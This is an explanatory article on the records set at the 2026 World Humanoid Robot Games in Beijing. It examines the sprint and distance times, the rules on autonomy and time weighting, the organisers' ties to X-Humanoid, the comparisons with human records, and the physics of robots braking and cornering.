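# Records set at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing

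## The Games, their rules and what counts as a record

The World Humanoid Robot Games are a yearly competition in Beijing in which robots of roughly human shape run, jump, fight, play football and do practical jobs such as restocking a shop shelf. The first edition took place in August 2025 and the second from 22 to 26 August 2026. The main athletics results were these:

| Event | Winning mark, 2025 | Best mark, 2026 | Human record (men) |
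|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 m | 1 min 28.03 s | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 m | 6 min 34.40 s | 2 min 21.64 s | 3 min 26.00 s |
| Standing high jump | 0.96 m | 3.40 m | 2.45 m (running high jump) |
| Standing long jump | 1.25 m | 4.83 m | no current official record |

### Hosts and owners

According to RoboCup's *WORLD HUMANOID ROBOT GAMES SHL*, four bodies host the Games: Beijing's municipal government, the state broadcaster China Media Group, the World Robot Cooperation Organization, and the Asia-Pacific confederation of RoboCup, an international robot football competition. Both editions took place in the National Speed Skating Oval, or "Ice Ribbon", which Beijing built for the 2022 Winter Olympics.

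At a press conference in June 2026, Liu Weiliang, a deputy director of Beijing's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology, described a plan to link results at the Games with robot sales, as Zheng and Yang reported in *Intl robot games eye industrial adoption* (2026). The organisers invited factories, hotels, universities and tourism operators to attend, and set aside rooms in the venue where robot makers could talk to them. The bureau's director, Jiang Guangzhi, is also deputy executive director of the Games' organising committee, according to ThePrint's *China raises the bar for 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026).

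The robots that set the three running marks in the table and the high jump mark all came from one Beijing company, the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics. It also translates its name as Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center and trades as X-Humanoid. Its running robot is Tiangong Ultra. The company was founded in November 2023. According to its World Robot Conference exhibitor profile, *Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics Co., Ltd*, China's industry ministry and the Beijing municipal government jointly unveiled a plaque in October 2024 making it a "national and local jointly-built" innovation centre.

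In a company brochure, X-Humanoid (2025) said its shareholders included the robot maker UBTech, the industrial group Jingcheng Machinery Electric, Xiaomi's robot business and Yizhuang Robot, but did not give their stakes. Yizhuang, or E-Town in English, is the Beijing development zone where X-Humanoid has its offices. X-Humanoid raised more public money in February 2026, when it closed its first financing round at more than 700 million yuan (about $100 million). Caixin's *Beijing Humanoid Robotics Hub Raises $100 Million in First Funding Round* (2026) lists E-Town Capital and the Beijing Robotics Industry Development Investment Fund among the investors, and describes the backing as a mix of state-backed investment vehicles and the technology company Baidu. The Wire China names the Beijing municipal government as a backer, alongside UBTech and Xiaomi.

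The city government co-hosts the Games and has invested in the company that dominated the track, and one of its senior officials helps run the organising committee. The size of the city's stake is unclear, and there is no evidence in these accounts that Jiang's bureau itself holds shares. The connection is worth knowing about even if nobody manipulated a result. Timed races leave little room for favouritism, and less than judged events such as gymnastics. The city's interest could have more influence on the rules, which determine what events are held and how much of the human body a robot can lack and still enter as a "humanoid".

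### How the second edition grew

The figures for the first Games come mostly from the Beijing Municipal Government's *2025 World Humanoid Robot Games Opens* (2025), and those for the second from its 15 August notice, *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026).

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 280 | 666 |
| Robots | more than 500 | 2,056 (registered) |
| Events | 26 | 51 |
| Competition sessions | 487 | 1,301 |
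| Scenario events | 6 | 21 |

A scenario event is a contest in a practical task, such as housework, hotel service or connecting a charging cable. The other 30 events in 2026 were competitive events in athletics, football, fighting, gymnastics, dance and newly added sports such as weightlifting and table tennis.

A week before the opening, the city published a count of 2,056 registered robots. Reports from the closing days give the same number for robots that took part. That would mean no robots dropped out, which is hard to believe of experimental machines, so 2,056 is best read as an upper limit. The number of robots per team rose from about two to about three.

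Teams came from 16 countries, the same number as in 2025, but most were Chinese. ThePrint counted 641 Chinese teams with 1,975 robots, and 25 teams with 81 robots from all other countries. Some of the foreign teams also used Chinese hardware. *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (Zhang, Tao and Sun, 2026) reports that a Dutch robot operator in the five-a-side football said his team used Chinese-made robots.

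### Size groups

In 2026 the organisers divided robots in some events into a large group and a small group. Tiangong Ultra won the large-size 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, and Zhang and colleagues also list the 38.15 seconds for 400 metres as a large-size record. Neither the city's notices nor the press reports state the height or weight that separated the two groups. Caixin reports that Tiangong Ultra was 1.8 metres tall at its half-marathon in April 2025, which gives a rough idea of the size of robots in the large group.

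The 2025 running events had no size classes. The World Humanoid Robot Games Organizing Committee's *2025世界人形机器人运动会比赛规则（第一批）* (2025), a first batch of competition rules dated 7 July 2025, required robots to have a torso, arms and two feet, with the distance from the effective centre of gravity to the soles of the feet between 40% and 70% of the robot's height. It set a minimum height, 0.8 metres, only for gymnastics and dance. Splitting the field by size in 2026 therefore gave small robots their own title to win, but it barely affects comparisons between the two years at the top end, because tall robots could also enter the open races in 2025.

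### Who steers the robot

A remote-controlled robot has a person steering it for some or all of the race. A fully autonomous one gets a start command and then completes the event with nobody steering. In 2025, teams in the running events could use either method, but they had to declare their choice before the race and could not switch partway through. The committee counted semi-autonomous running, where the robot does part of the work and a person corrects it, as remote control. Operators controlled their robots wirelessly from three-metre-wide strips along the inside and outside of the track, and a robot received a 30-second penalty if its operator stepped out of the strip.

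To reward the harder method, the committee multiplied each robot's time by a weighting: 1 for remote control and 0.8 for full autonomy. In symbols,

final time = *w* × race time, with *w* = 1 (remote-controlled) or *w* = 0.8 (fully autonomous).

An autonomous robot could take up to 25% longer than a remote-controlled one without losing to it, so an autonomous time of 100 seconds tied with a remote-controlled time of 80. The jumps were not weighted this way, and the best distance or height decided the placing however the robot was controlled.

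Times from 2025 are difficult to compare with those from other years because a published time may be the weighted result rather than the measured time. Tiangong Ultra ran its winning 100 metres autonomously, so if its published time of 21.50 seconds already includes the 0.8 multiplier, its measured time was about 26.9 seconds. The 2025 rules also do not specify whether a time penalty is added before or after the multiplication.

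The definition of "fully autonomous" covers who steers the robot, but not how much the robot has to see or decide. Keeping to a straight lane for 100 metres and finding a ball among moving opponents both count as autonomous, though the first takes far less judgement. The committee did forbid teams to place markers in the arena, so a runner could not simply follow beacons its team had set up.

### What changed in 2026

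The organisers required autonomy in nearly all of the athletics. Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games to Run in Beijing in August!* (2026) announced in early June that only fully autonomous robots could enter the 100 metres. The city's August notice extended the requirement to all track events and other competitive events, "except for the 100m and 400m hurdle races".

That exception is badly worded, but it is best read as exempting two obstacle races, one over 100 metres and one over 400 metres. It could also be read as exempting the 100 metre sprint and a 400 metre hurdles race, in which case a person might have been steering the robot that ran 8.64 seconds. However, the June announcement had singled out the sprint as autonomous-only. The 2025 programme already included a 100 metre obstacle race, in which robots crossed ten obstacles, including pebbles, stairs,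 a narrow beam and several slopes, with a single low hurdle near the end. The 2026 Games also had a 400 metre obstacle race separate from the flat 400 metres, and *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports the two on consecutive days. "Hurdle" looks like a loose translation of the Chinese word for obstacle. The same notice also announces that the organisers had removed preliminary rounds, yet it advertises preliminaries in the 100 and 400 metres for the opening night.

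Cui Jie, a referee at both Games, told Zhang and colleagues that many events had relied on remote control in 2025 and that the shift to autonomy was clearest in the running events, which fits this reading. The old weighting also loses its purpose in a race where every runner is autonomous, because multiplying all the times by the same number doesn't change the placings.

Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026) states that more than 40% of the events required robots to operate autonomously. This could be literally true, but it probably confuses autonomous events with scenario events. Scenario events made up 21 of the 51 (41%), and Liu had said at the June press conference that more than 40% of the events were scenario contests. These were the events in which autonomy was mostly optional. The city said that their rules "encourage" it, and a team that relied on an operator could still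 score, though for fewer points.

The share of events that required autonomy was probably higher than Live Science's figure. If the two obstacle races were the only exceptions among the 30 competitive events, 28 of the 51 total events required it, or 55%. The true share may be a little lower, because kickboxing reportedly still allowed a human operator and the obstacle races may have counted as more than two events if the organisers split them by size. But about nine of the 30 competitive events would have to be exempt to bring the share down to Live Science's figure.

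The organisers also cut the time limits, beyond which a robot counts as not having finished:

| Race | Limit, 2025 | Limit, 2026 | Slowest average speed allowed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 3 min | 1 min | 6.0 km/h |
| 400 m | 15 min | 5 min | 4.8 km/h |
| 1,500 m | 40 min | 15 min | 6.0 km/h |

A person walking briskly could still meet these limits, and all three winners of 2025 would have finished well within them. The cut did not affect the records. It removed the slowest robots, which in 2025 could cover the track at two kilometres an hour and still get a result.

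The organisers also made the take-off rules for the standing long jump more specific, put obstacle racers in two lanes so that they ran head to head, and raised the number of referees by 100, to 223.

### What "record" means here

People's Daily's *A closer look at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026) correctly calls the 8.64-second time a new Games record, meaning the best mark a robot has made at either edition. No athletics federation ratifies Games records, and there is only one earlier edition to compare with. A Games record is also not a record for robots in general, since a robot may have gone faster on a test track or at another meeting.

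The 2025 rules borrowed much from human athletics. The clock stopped when the robot's torso reached the finish line, so a head or an outstretched arm did not count. Other rules had no human counterpart. Robots started from a standing position, and one that lifted a foot between "on your marks" and the gun took a two-second penalty instead of having to start again. They ran in every second lane, leaving the lanes between them empty as buffers, and could stray into these on the straight without penalty if they did not obstruct others. If a robot fell, its handlers could, with the referee's permission, walk on and stand it up while the clock ran. The city's notices for 2026 do not mention these points, so some may have changed.

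Zhang and colleagues compare the robots' times with human ones but add that the two are not directly comparable because the rules and conditions differ. The comparison is still meaningful for the flat races, where robots and humans cover the same distance on two legs. It is less meaningful for the high jump, because the human record of 2.45 metres is for a jump over a bar with a run-up, while the robots jumped from a standstill. Under the 2025 rules, officials measured the height of the lowest part of the robot's body at the top of the leap. The standing long jump has no current men's world record to compare with the robots' 4.83 metres, because athletics federations stopped contesting the event at the top level long ago.

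Reports differ on some marks. Live Science gives the best high jump of 2026 as 2.88 metres, but Zhang and colleagues report that a team called Tianzhuo raised it to 3.40 metres on 25 August, and People's Daily gives the same figure. For the best jump of 2025, Live Science gives 0.95 metres and Zhang and colleagues give 0.96.

The record holders are hard to identify because sources can name the team, its robot or the robot's maker as the winner. People's Daily credits the sprint, the 400 metres and the high jump to Tiangong Ultra. Live Science credits the 1,500 metres to "Team Tianzhuo's Tiangong Ultra", and Zhang and Chen mention a Tianjiao team that also ran on X-Humanoid's technology. Under the 2025 rules, the team and the maker could be different, because a team could enter a robot it had built, bought or rented. Each team could enter only one robot in each individual event. If the same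 rule held in 2026, a maker that wanted several of its robots in one race needed several teams to enter them.

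## The 100 metres: from 21.50 to 8.64 seconds

### The 2025 final

Four robots ran in the first 100 metre final at the Games, on 17 August 2025. Two were H1s, made by the Chinese company Unitree, and two were Tiangong Ultras. The sprint had one of the largest fields that year, with 90 robots in 23 heats, and two rounds reduced it to four. Operators steered the H1s by remote control, while the Tiangong Ultras ran autonomously, using cameras to keep to their lanes.

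According to Yu (2025), in *Humanoid Robots Sprint in Beijing*, the H1s got away first and finished in 22.08 and 24.53 seconds, but a Tiangong Ultra won the gold medal with 21.50. That looks like a narrow win on the track, and it wasn't one. An H1 crossed the line first, according to Huanqiu's *人形机器人,更快更高更强*, so the 21.50 seconds must be the time after the organisers had applied the 0.8 weighting for autonomous robots. Dividing by the weighting gives the time that the robot took to run the race:

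21.50 s ÷ 0.8 = 26.875 s, or about 26.9 s.

Unless time penalties distort the figures, the champion reached the line almost five seconds after the first H1 and more than two seconds after the second. The champion could have taken 27.6 seconds and still tied for gold (22.08 ÷ 0.8 = 27.6).

The final wasn't the fastest race of 2025 either. Yu reports that the H1s had run close to 20 seconds in the semi-finals a day earlier. There are therefore four different 2025 times that one could set against the 8.64 seconds of 2026:

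| 2025 time | What it measures | Average speed | Speed-up to 8.64 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21.50 s | Winner's weighted result | not a real speed | 2.5 times |
| 26.9 s | Winner's actual run, autonomous | 3.7 m/s | 3.1 times |
| 22.08 s | Fastest actual run in the final, remote-controlled | 4.5 m/s | 2.6 times |
| about 20 s | Fastest semi-final runs, remote-controlled | 5.0 m/s | 2.3 times |

Most press reports use the top row. On that basis, *Autonomous athletes* (相, 2026), a Beijing Review article, puts the improvement at nearly 13 seconds, but this compares a weighted time with a measured one. Running autonomously, Tiangong Ultra improved by about 18 seconds and tripled its speed. The fastest robot in 2026 was about 2.3 times as fast as the fastest in 2025, regardless of how they were controlled. This second comparison is a fairer measure of how fast robots can run, because the best robots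 in 2025 used remote control, which was then the quicker method.

All of this assumes that the 2026 times are unweighted, which they almost certainly are. Beijing Municipal Government (2026) had announced by April that the sprint would be fully autonomous, and Beijing News' *解码机器人赛跑* (2026) confirms that operators could steer only in the two obstacle races. The organisers dropped the weighting even in those races, as 阳 (2026) reported in June in *机器人“全自主”奔跑！世界人形机器人运动会再升级*. It would be strange to keep it in the sprint, where every robot ran autonomously, after dropping it in races where control methods differed.

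The times also suggest that the race result was not weighted. Honor, a Chinese smartphone company, reported that its robot Lightning ran 9.32 seconds in practice, and the same model ran 9.47 in its first race. If 9.47 were a weighted time, Lightning would actually have taken 11.84 seconds, about two and a half seconds more than in practice.

### From practice to final in 2026

Robots were already close to human sprinting speed in the spring of 2026. Beijing Municipal Government's *Race to Start This Weekend! Robot Runners Gear up*, a notice from April, says Unitree's H1 reached a peak speed of 10 metres per second in testing and describes this as a world record for humanoid robots. A robot with that peak speed would need more than 10 seconds to run 100 metres from rest, because it has to accelerate first.

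Lightning looked like the favourite before the Games. It had won the Beijing half-marathon in April in 50 minutes 26 seconds, and Honor then lengthened its legs by 10 centimetres to 1.05 metres, according to Majumdar (2026), in *Chinese robot beats Usain Bolt's 100m world record*. Ibrahim and Chan (2026), in *Humanoid Chinese robots are smashing running records set by humans*, cite Honor's figures of 9.32 seconds for the practice run and 14.5 metres per second for its peak speed.

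Tiangong Ultra raced Lightning on the opening night, 22 August. It fell behind early, overtook Lightning near the finish and won in 9.39 seconds to Lightning's 9.47, as Baptista, Wang and Diviggiano reported for Reuters. Both robots beat the human record of 9.58 seconds, which Usain Bolt set in Berlin in 2009.

There may have been faster runs the same night. Beijing News' *机器人中短跑一年内全面超越人类* (2026) credits Tiangong Ultra with 9.34 and then 9.32 seconds in heats after the opening ceremony, despite mistakes at the start. Reuters does not mention these runs, and three days later it still treated 9.39 as the time to beat. Lightning's practice time was also 9.32, so the newspaper may have confused the two robots, although it repeated the figure the next day. Both models ran under nine seconds on 25 August, so the discrepancy no longer affects the record.

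According to iFeng's *8.86秒轻松超越博尔特！人形机器人百米竞速再次刷新纪录* (2026), Lightning ran 8.94 seconds in the semi-finals, a Games record that lasted until a Tiangong Ultra ran 8.86. The state broadcaster CCTV timed the faster run at 8.85, as quoted in Yicai's *8.64秒！机器人再破百米纪录* (2026). All five robots that qualified for the final had beaten Bolt's time.

A Tiangong Ultra won the large-group final on 26 August in 8.64 seconds. Some early copies of the Associated Press story gave the time as 8.84 seconds, which the agency later corrected, according to a note in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100 meter record again as sparks* (2026). The correct time is 0.22 seconds faster than in the semi-final and 0.75 seconds faster than in the opening race four days earlier.

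Xinhua's *8秒64，机器人“百米飞人赛”实现突破* (2026) names the five finalists as Tianjiao, Tianxiao, Feileishen, Jinghong Power and Fenghuo Shandian. Tianjiao won and Fenghuo Shandian came third. Xinhua gives no times for the four beaten teams, but 相 reports that all four finished in under 9.58 seconds. This is in some ways better evidence of progress than the winning time, because a lucky start or a timing error can produce a single fast run but is unlikely to have helped five robots from several teams on two consecutive days.

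The small group was much slower. Its winner took 11.98 seconds, averaging 8.3 metres per second, which a good amateur sprinter can match. That time on the track would still have won the 2025 final by about ten seconds.

### Teams and robot models

Many reports name Tiangong Ultra as the winner of every round, as though a single robot had run them all. Tiangong Ultra is a model, and several teams entered one. Three teams that matter here also have very similar names:

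| Team | 100 metre result in 2026 | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Tianzhuo | 9.39 s on the opening night | Tiangong Ultra |
| Tianjiao | 8.64 s, winner of the large group | Tiangong Ultra |
| Tianxiao | Finalist in the large group | Tiangong Ultra |
| Tianxiao | 11.98 s, winner of the small group | model not named |

Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Underway in Beijing* (2026) is the source for the opening-night credit, and Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026) gives the same credit. Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026) lists the two winning teams in the finals. Tianxiao's small-group robot was probably a Tiangong Omni, a smaller X-Humanoid model that won the small-group 400 metres.

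Tianzhuo was not among the five finalists, so the robot that first beat Bolt's time at the Games did not run the 8.64. Jiang and Baptista, also writing for Reuters, say one robot rapidly improved from 9.39 to 8.86 to 8.64 seconds, and CCTV's wording can be read as crediting Tianjiao with all three times. But the city government and Global Times both credit Tianzhuo with the first, so it is safer to treat the sequence as the progress of a model that at least two teams were running. Some of the 0.75 seconds between the first and last times may reflect differences between individual machines or their engineers rather than progress made during the week.

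The other finalists are harder to match with makers. Global Times reported that Jinghong Power had used Honor's Lightning in the 400 metres, and the team probably used it again in the sprint. Fenghuo Shandian may have used it too, since "Shandian" is the Chinese word for lightning and the Chinese name of Honor's robot, but the name isn't proof. At least two of the five finalists were Tiangong Ultras, and two or more were probably Lightnings. If so, the final was deep because several teams ran the same two very fast designs, rather than because five makers had each built a fast sprinter.

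### Comparison with Usain Bolt

The winning robot ran the 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, an average of 11.57 metres per second (41.7 km/h). Bolt ran it in 9.58 seconds, an average of 10.44 metres per second (37.6 km/h), so the robot's average speed was 11% higher. If they had raced, Bolt would have been about 11 metres from the line when the robot crossed it.

Robots seem to gain their advantage late in the race. One can see this from Honor's figures for Lightning with a crude model, in which a runner accelerates evenly at a rate *a* up to a top speed *v* and then holds that speed. The time for 100 metres is then

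*T* = 100/*v* + *v*/2*a*.

With *v* = 14.5 m/s and *T* = 9.32 s, the acceleration is about 3.0 m/s², and Lightning needs 4.8 seconds and 35 metres to reach full speed. Bolt's top speed in Berlin was a little over 12 m/s. With his reaction time excluded, the same formula gives about 4.7 m/s² for him. Real sprinters don't accelerate evenly, and Bolt was still gaining speed after halfway, so these figures are useful only for comparison. Lightning's top speed was nearly a fifth higher than Bolt's, but it finished only 0.26 seconds faster because it lost so much time accelerating.

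The top speed in the 8.64-second run has not been published. If that robot also peaked at 14.5 m/s, it must have accelerated at about 4.2 m/s², close to Bolt's figure in this model. If it accelerated no faster than Lightning did in practice, it must have reached more than 17 m/s. Guo Yijie, who leads Tiangong Ultra's development, told Beijing News that the team had tuned the robot for fast acceleration in the 100 metres and for fast cornering in the longer races. This makes faster acceleration a more plausible explanation than a higher top speed.

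The value of the comparison with Bolt also depends on the race conditions, including the start. A human sprinter crouches in starting blocks and reacts to the gun. In Beijing, an operator heard the gun and sent the robot a start command, after which it ran autonomously. Han Gang, a motion control specialist at X-Humanoid, told Beijing News that the robot also takes time to start moving after the command, a delay engineers try to shorten through training in simulation. The 8.64 seconds therefore includes the operator's reaction time and the robot's delay, just as Bolt's 9.58 seconds includes his reaction time of 0.146 seconds.

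An operator who anticipated the gun perfectly, by cheating or guessing, might save one or two tenths of a second. In human athletics, a runner who moves less than a tenth of a second after the gun has made a false start, since nobody can react that fast. The 2025 rules for the Games penalised a robot that lifted a foot before the gun, but set no minimum reaction time. None of the reports includes the operators' reaction times in 2026.

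The timing equipment is also undocumented, and the 2025 rules do not specify it. Humanoid Guide's *Tiangong Ultra clocks 9.39 seconds in 100 metre sprint* (2026) criticised accounts of the opening race for omitting the timing method and the start protocol. Beijing News has since described the start, but not how the race was timed. Times in hundredths of a second suggest electronic timing. If officials used stopwatches instead, the recorded times would probably be about a quarter of a second too fast, and the true winning time would be nearer 8.9 seconds.

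Bolt had a legal tailwind of 0.9 metres per second, probably worth less than a tenth of a second, while the robots ran indoors. The robots had to wear rubber soles, and referees at check-in rejected spikes, which human sprinters use for grip. The 2025 track was synthetic, like Berlin's, but reports of the 2026 races do not describe the track, so its hardness and grip are unknown.

Together these unknowns could shift the comparison by a few tenths of a second. That isn't enough to overturn the result of the final, where the margin over Bolt was 0.94 seconds. But the opening-night time beat Bolt's by only 0.19 seconds, and an early command or a hand-held stopwatch could account for all of that. The claim in the 22 August headlines that a robot had beaten the human record was therefore slightly uncertain until the races of 25 and 26 August put it beyond reasonable doubt.

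### Crashes and fires after the finish

Hardly any of the fast robots could stop. Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that on the opening night they ran into a thick mat that the organisers had placed several metres beyond the finish line. Tianzhuo's robot lost its balance and crashed straight after running 9.39 seconds. Another robot fell and caught fire after finishing its preliminary.

In one semi-final, the robot that ran 8.86 seconds hit the mat and collapsed, and a small fire broke out in its torso, according to Baptista and colleagues. In the other, a robot broke apart mid-race. After the final, several robots, including the champion, hit the padded barrier. AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) describes sparks flying from some of them as staff sprayed them with fire extinguishers. Helpers carried almost all the finalists away on stretchers.

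The main reason is lack of room. The 2025 rulebook of the World Humanoid Robot Games Organizing Committee describes an oval track with straights 110.43 metres long. If the organisers used the same track in 2026 and put the start at the beginning of a straight, 10.43 metres were left after the finish. The distance to the mat was probably shorter, because a robot needs some space behind the start line. The layout may also have changed, since five robots ran in the 2026 final and the 2025 plan had only four racing lanes, with empty lanes between them.

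A runner that crosses the line at speed *v* and stops within a distance *d* slows at an average rate of *v*²/(2*d*). The winner's speed at the line is unknown, so the table uses its average speed as a low estimate and Lightning's peak speed as a higher one. The human figures are typical of a sprinter who slows gradually into the bend of an outdoor track.

| Runner | Speed at the line | Stopping distance | Braking needed |
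|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, low estimate | 11.57 m/s | 10.43 m | 6.4 m/s² |
| Robot, higher estimate | 14.5 m/s | 10.43 m | 10.1 m/s² |
| Robot, higher estimate, braking starts 0.2 s late | 14.5 m/s | 7.5 m | 14.0 m/s² |
| Human sprinter | 12 m/s | 40 m | 1.8 m/s² |

The robots would have had to brake about three and a half to eight times as hard as the human. A two-legged runner can brake only as hard as its soles grip, and for rubber on a running track the limit is probably around 9.8 m/s², the acceleration due to gravity. The two higher estimates would therefore be at or beyond the grip any shoe could provide.

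Balance makes braking harder still. When a runner brakes, the ground pushes its feet backwards while its body carries on, so it has to lean back to avoid pitching over. The tangent of the lean angle from the vertical is roughly the braking rate divided by gravitational acceleration. That angle is about 10 degrees for the human sprinter, and for the robots it is 33 degrees on the low estimate and 46 on the higher one, with their legs still taking several steps a second. Human sprinters face a milder version of this problem in indoor 60 metre races, where organisers also put padding at the end of the straight.

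The third row includes a 0.2-second delay because a person had to tell the robot to stop. Chen Bin, who supervised the athletics, told Beijing News that operators had followed behind the robots in 2025 but could no longer keep up. Referees used an intercom to prompt the operators to send a stop command from a distance. A robot at 14.5 metres per second covers almost three metres in 0.2 seconds, and a person may well need longer to hear the prompt and press a button. Chen also said that the robots could not stop straight after the line even if the command came immediately, as the calculations also suggest.

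Tiangong Ultra could run by itself but needed help to stop. It carried a map of the hall that gave its position to within centimetres, so in principle its software could have started braking at the line with no delay. But teams had little reason to work on this, because the clock had already stopped and a crash did not affect their results unless it wrecked the robot before its next race. In an interview for Xinhua's *工程师解密人形机器人百米跑，为啥最后都要“撞墙”* (2026), Gao Dawei, an engineer with Tianxiao, said that his team had accepted a compromise to get the most performance out of the robot. The headline is about why the sprinters all end up hitting the wall, so he presumably meant that the team had put speed ahead of stopping.

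A robot that runs into the mat at 11.57 metres per second without braking hits it as hard as if it had fallen from a height of 6.8 metres. At 14.5 metres per second, the equivalent height is 10.7 metres. Neither Reuters nor AP gives a cause for the fires, but damaged batteries or power cables are likely causes. The power supply is in the torso, which hits the mat, and Guo told Beijing News that the races require a supply that can discharge at very high power.

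Teams could repair their robots between rounds in the venue's underground car park, which the organisers had turned into a workshop with 24 repair stations, open from seven in the morning until eleven at night. In 2025 a team could not replace its robot during an event. If that rule still applied, and if the robot that caught fire in the semi-final was Tianjiao's, as CCTV's wording seems to imply, its engineers had about a day to repair it before it ran the 100 metres in 8.64 seconds.

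Humanoid Guide pointed out after the opening night that the robots had not demonstrated controlled braking, which a fast robot would need around people or industrial equipment. This is a fair criticism, but the winning robot would still have beaten the human record if it had been required to brake. If it had a top speed of 14.5 metres per second, could brake at 3 m/s² without falling, and had to stop within the 10.43 metres past the finish, it would have had to start slowing down about 25 metres before the line and cross it at 7.9 metres per second. This would have added roughly half a second, for a time of about 9.1 seconds. The same requirement on the opening night would have turned 9.39 seconds into about 9.9, slower than Bolt.

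## The 400 and 1,500 metres

A Tiangong Ultra won the large-group 400 metres on 23 August 2026 in 38.15 seconds. Unlike the sprinters, it stayed on its feet as it stopped. China National Radio's *“冰丝带”竞速！* (2026) describes it braking sharply after the line without slipping. Wayde van Niekerk of South Africa set the human record of 43.03 seconds at the 2016 Olympics in Rio. At his average pace in that race, he would have been about 45 metres from the line when the robot finished.

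That evening another Tiangong Ultra won the 1,500 metres in 2:21.64. Hicham El Guerrouj of Morocco has held the human record of 3:26.00 since 1998. At his average pace in that race, he would have had about 470 metres left when the robot finished.

| Race | Team | Robot | Time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m, large group | Tiangong | Tiangong Ultra | 38.15 s | 10.48 m/s |
| | Zhuifeng Zaizai | Lightning | 39.45 s | 10.14 m/s |
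| | Jinghong Power | Lightning | 39.66 s | 10.09 m/s |
| | Honor Shuangchi | Lightning | 40.08 s | 9.98 m/s |
| 400 m, small group | X-Humanoid robot | Tiangong Omni | 45.66 s | 8.76 m/s |
| 1,500 m | Tianzhuo | Tiangong Ultra | 2:21.64 | 10.59 m/s |
| | Feileishen | model not named | 2:30.00 | 10.00 m/s |
| | Fenghuo Shandian | Lightning | 2:30.22 | 9.99 m/s |

### The finals and the 2025 winners

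All four finalists in the large-group 400 metres beat the human record, according to times listed by Global Times. A Tiangong Ultra had already beaten the record on the opening night, winning its heat in 39.70 seconds. China National Radio reports that the team had prepared several speed settings and used a cautious one in the round before the final, which the robot ran in 44.6 seconds.

Sun, Tao and colleagues (2026) report in *Can humanoid robots move beyond the games?* that the winner tripped over a rival lying on the track, recovered and still finished in 38.15 seconds. That is hard to reconcile with a final in which the slowest robot finished less than two seconds behind the winner, so the stumble may have happened in an earlier round.

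Thirty-four teams took part in the 1,500 metres, according to 每经网's *2分21秒63 天卓队夺得人形机器人1500米冠军* (2026), and Beijing News reports that the first six robots beat El Guerrouj's time. Sun and colleagues credit Fenghuo Shandian's 2:30.22 to Honor's Lightning, which makes it more likely that the team's sprinter was also a Lightning.

The 1,500 metres was probably timed electronically. 每经网, which took its report from CCTV, puts the gap between second and third at 0.222 seconds, and a hand-held stopwatch can't reliably measure thousandths of a second. 每经网 also gives the winning time as 2:21.63, and rounding a time in thousandths in two different ways could explain the missing hundredth.

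The winners in 2025 were much slower. A Unitree H1 entered by Gaoyi Technology won the 400 metres in 1:28.03, ahead of two Tiangong Ultras, according to Yicai's *从“害羞狂奔”到1500米耐力赛* (2026). Another H1 won the 1,500 metres in 6:34.40. Both winners were probably remote-controlled, like the H1s in the 2025 sprint final, although the reports of these two races do not confirm it. If so, the weighting for autonomous robots did not change their times, and the winning speed rose by a factor of 2.3 over 400 metres and 2.8 over 1,500.

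Tiangong Ultra improved by more than that. If it ran the 400 metres autonomously in 2025, as it did the sprint, its time was multiplied by 0.8 and was still slower than the H1's 88.03 seconds. Leaving penalties aside, its actual time must then have been more than 110 seconds, so it was nearly three times as fast in 2026. Much of the gain came in the last month before the Games. Han Gang of X-Humanoid told China National Radio that the robot had been running at 7 metres per second a month before they began, or 400 metres in 57 seconds.

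Unitree had won no athletics medals in 2026 by the end of that day, while X-Humanoid's robots had won three golds. Two first-year students from Capital Normal University had a month to prepare a robot for the 400 metres, and it did not finish.

### Tiangong Omni and its time penalty

The small group was for robots under 1.4 metres tall, according to TVB News' *12 gold medals awarded on second day of World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026). Tiangong Omni won its 400 metres in 45.66 seconds, leaning far forward with its hands near its face. It covered more than six times its height per second, compared with 5.8 times for Tiangong Ultra, if that robot was still 1.8 metres tall.

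X-Humanoid's engineers had planned a human-style arm swing. They trained the robot in simulation, where software rewarded it for running well, and over many repetitions it settled on the face-covering posture instead. Han said in Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026) that fast arm swings load the shoulder joints, which heat up and use more energy, and that the robot could not have kept swinging its arms that way for 400 metres.

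Beijing News reports that the 45.66 seconds includes a time penalty, which most other reports leave out, but it does not give the penalty's size or the reason for it. Under the 2025 rules, a false start added two seconds and cutting a bend added three. If either penalty applied here, Omni ran 43.66 or 42.66 seconds, and the second time would have beaten van Niekerk's record. Han said the team's goal had been to beat the record, which suggests that Omni missed it even without the penalty, but he may have meant only the official result.

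### Running the bends

A sprinter on a straight track has to stay upright and keep going forwards. In the longer races a robot also has to turn, and turning gets harder very quickly as speed rises. The ground has to push a runner towards the centre of the bend with a sideways acceleration of

*a* = *v*²/*r*,

where *v* is the runner's speed and *r* is the radius of the bend. The runner leans inwards to keep its balance, and the angle depends on *a* in the same way as the backward lean of a braking sprinter depends on the braking rate.

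The 2025 rulebook of the World Humanoid Robot Games Organizing Committee gives the inner radius of the bends as 24.02 metres. At 10.48 metres per second, the winner's average speed in 2026, the sideways acceleration on such a bend is 10.48² ÷ 24.02, or about 4.6 m/s². A standard outdoor running track has a radius of about 36.5 metres, so human runners have a much easier turn:

| Runner | Speed | Radius | Sideways acceleration | Lean |
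|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1, 2025 winner | 4.54 m/s | 24.02 m | 0.9 m/s² | 5° |
| Human at 400 m record pace | 9.30 m/s | 36.5 m | 2.4 m/s² | 14° |
| Tiangong Ultra, 2026 winner | 10.48 m/s | 24.02 m | 4.6 m/s² | 25° |
| Robot at Lightning's top sprint speed | 14.5 m/s | 24.02 m | 8.8 m/s² | 42° |

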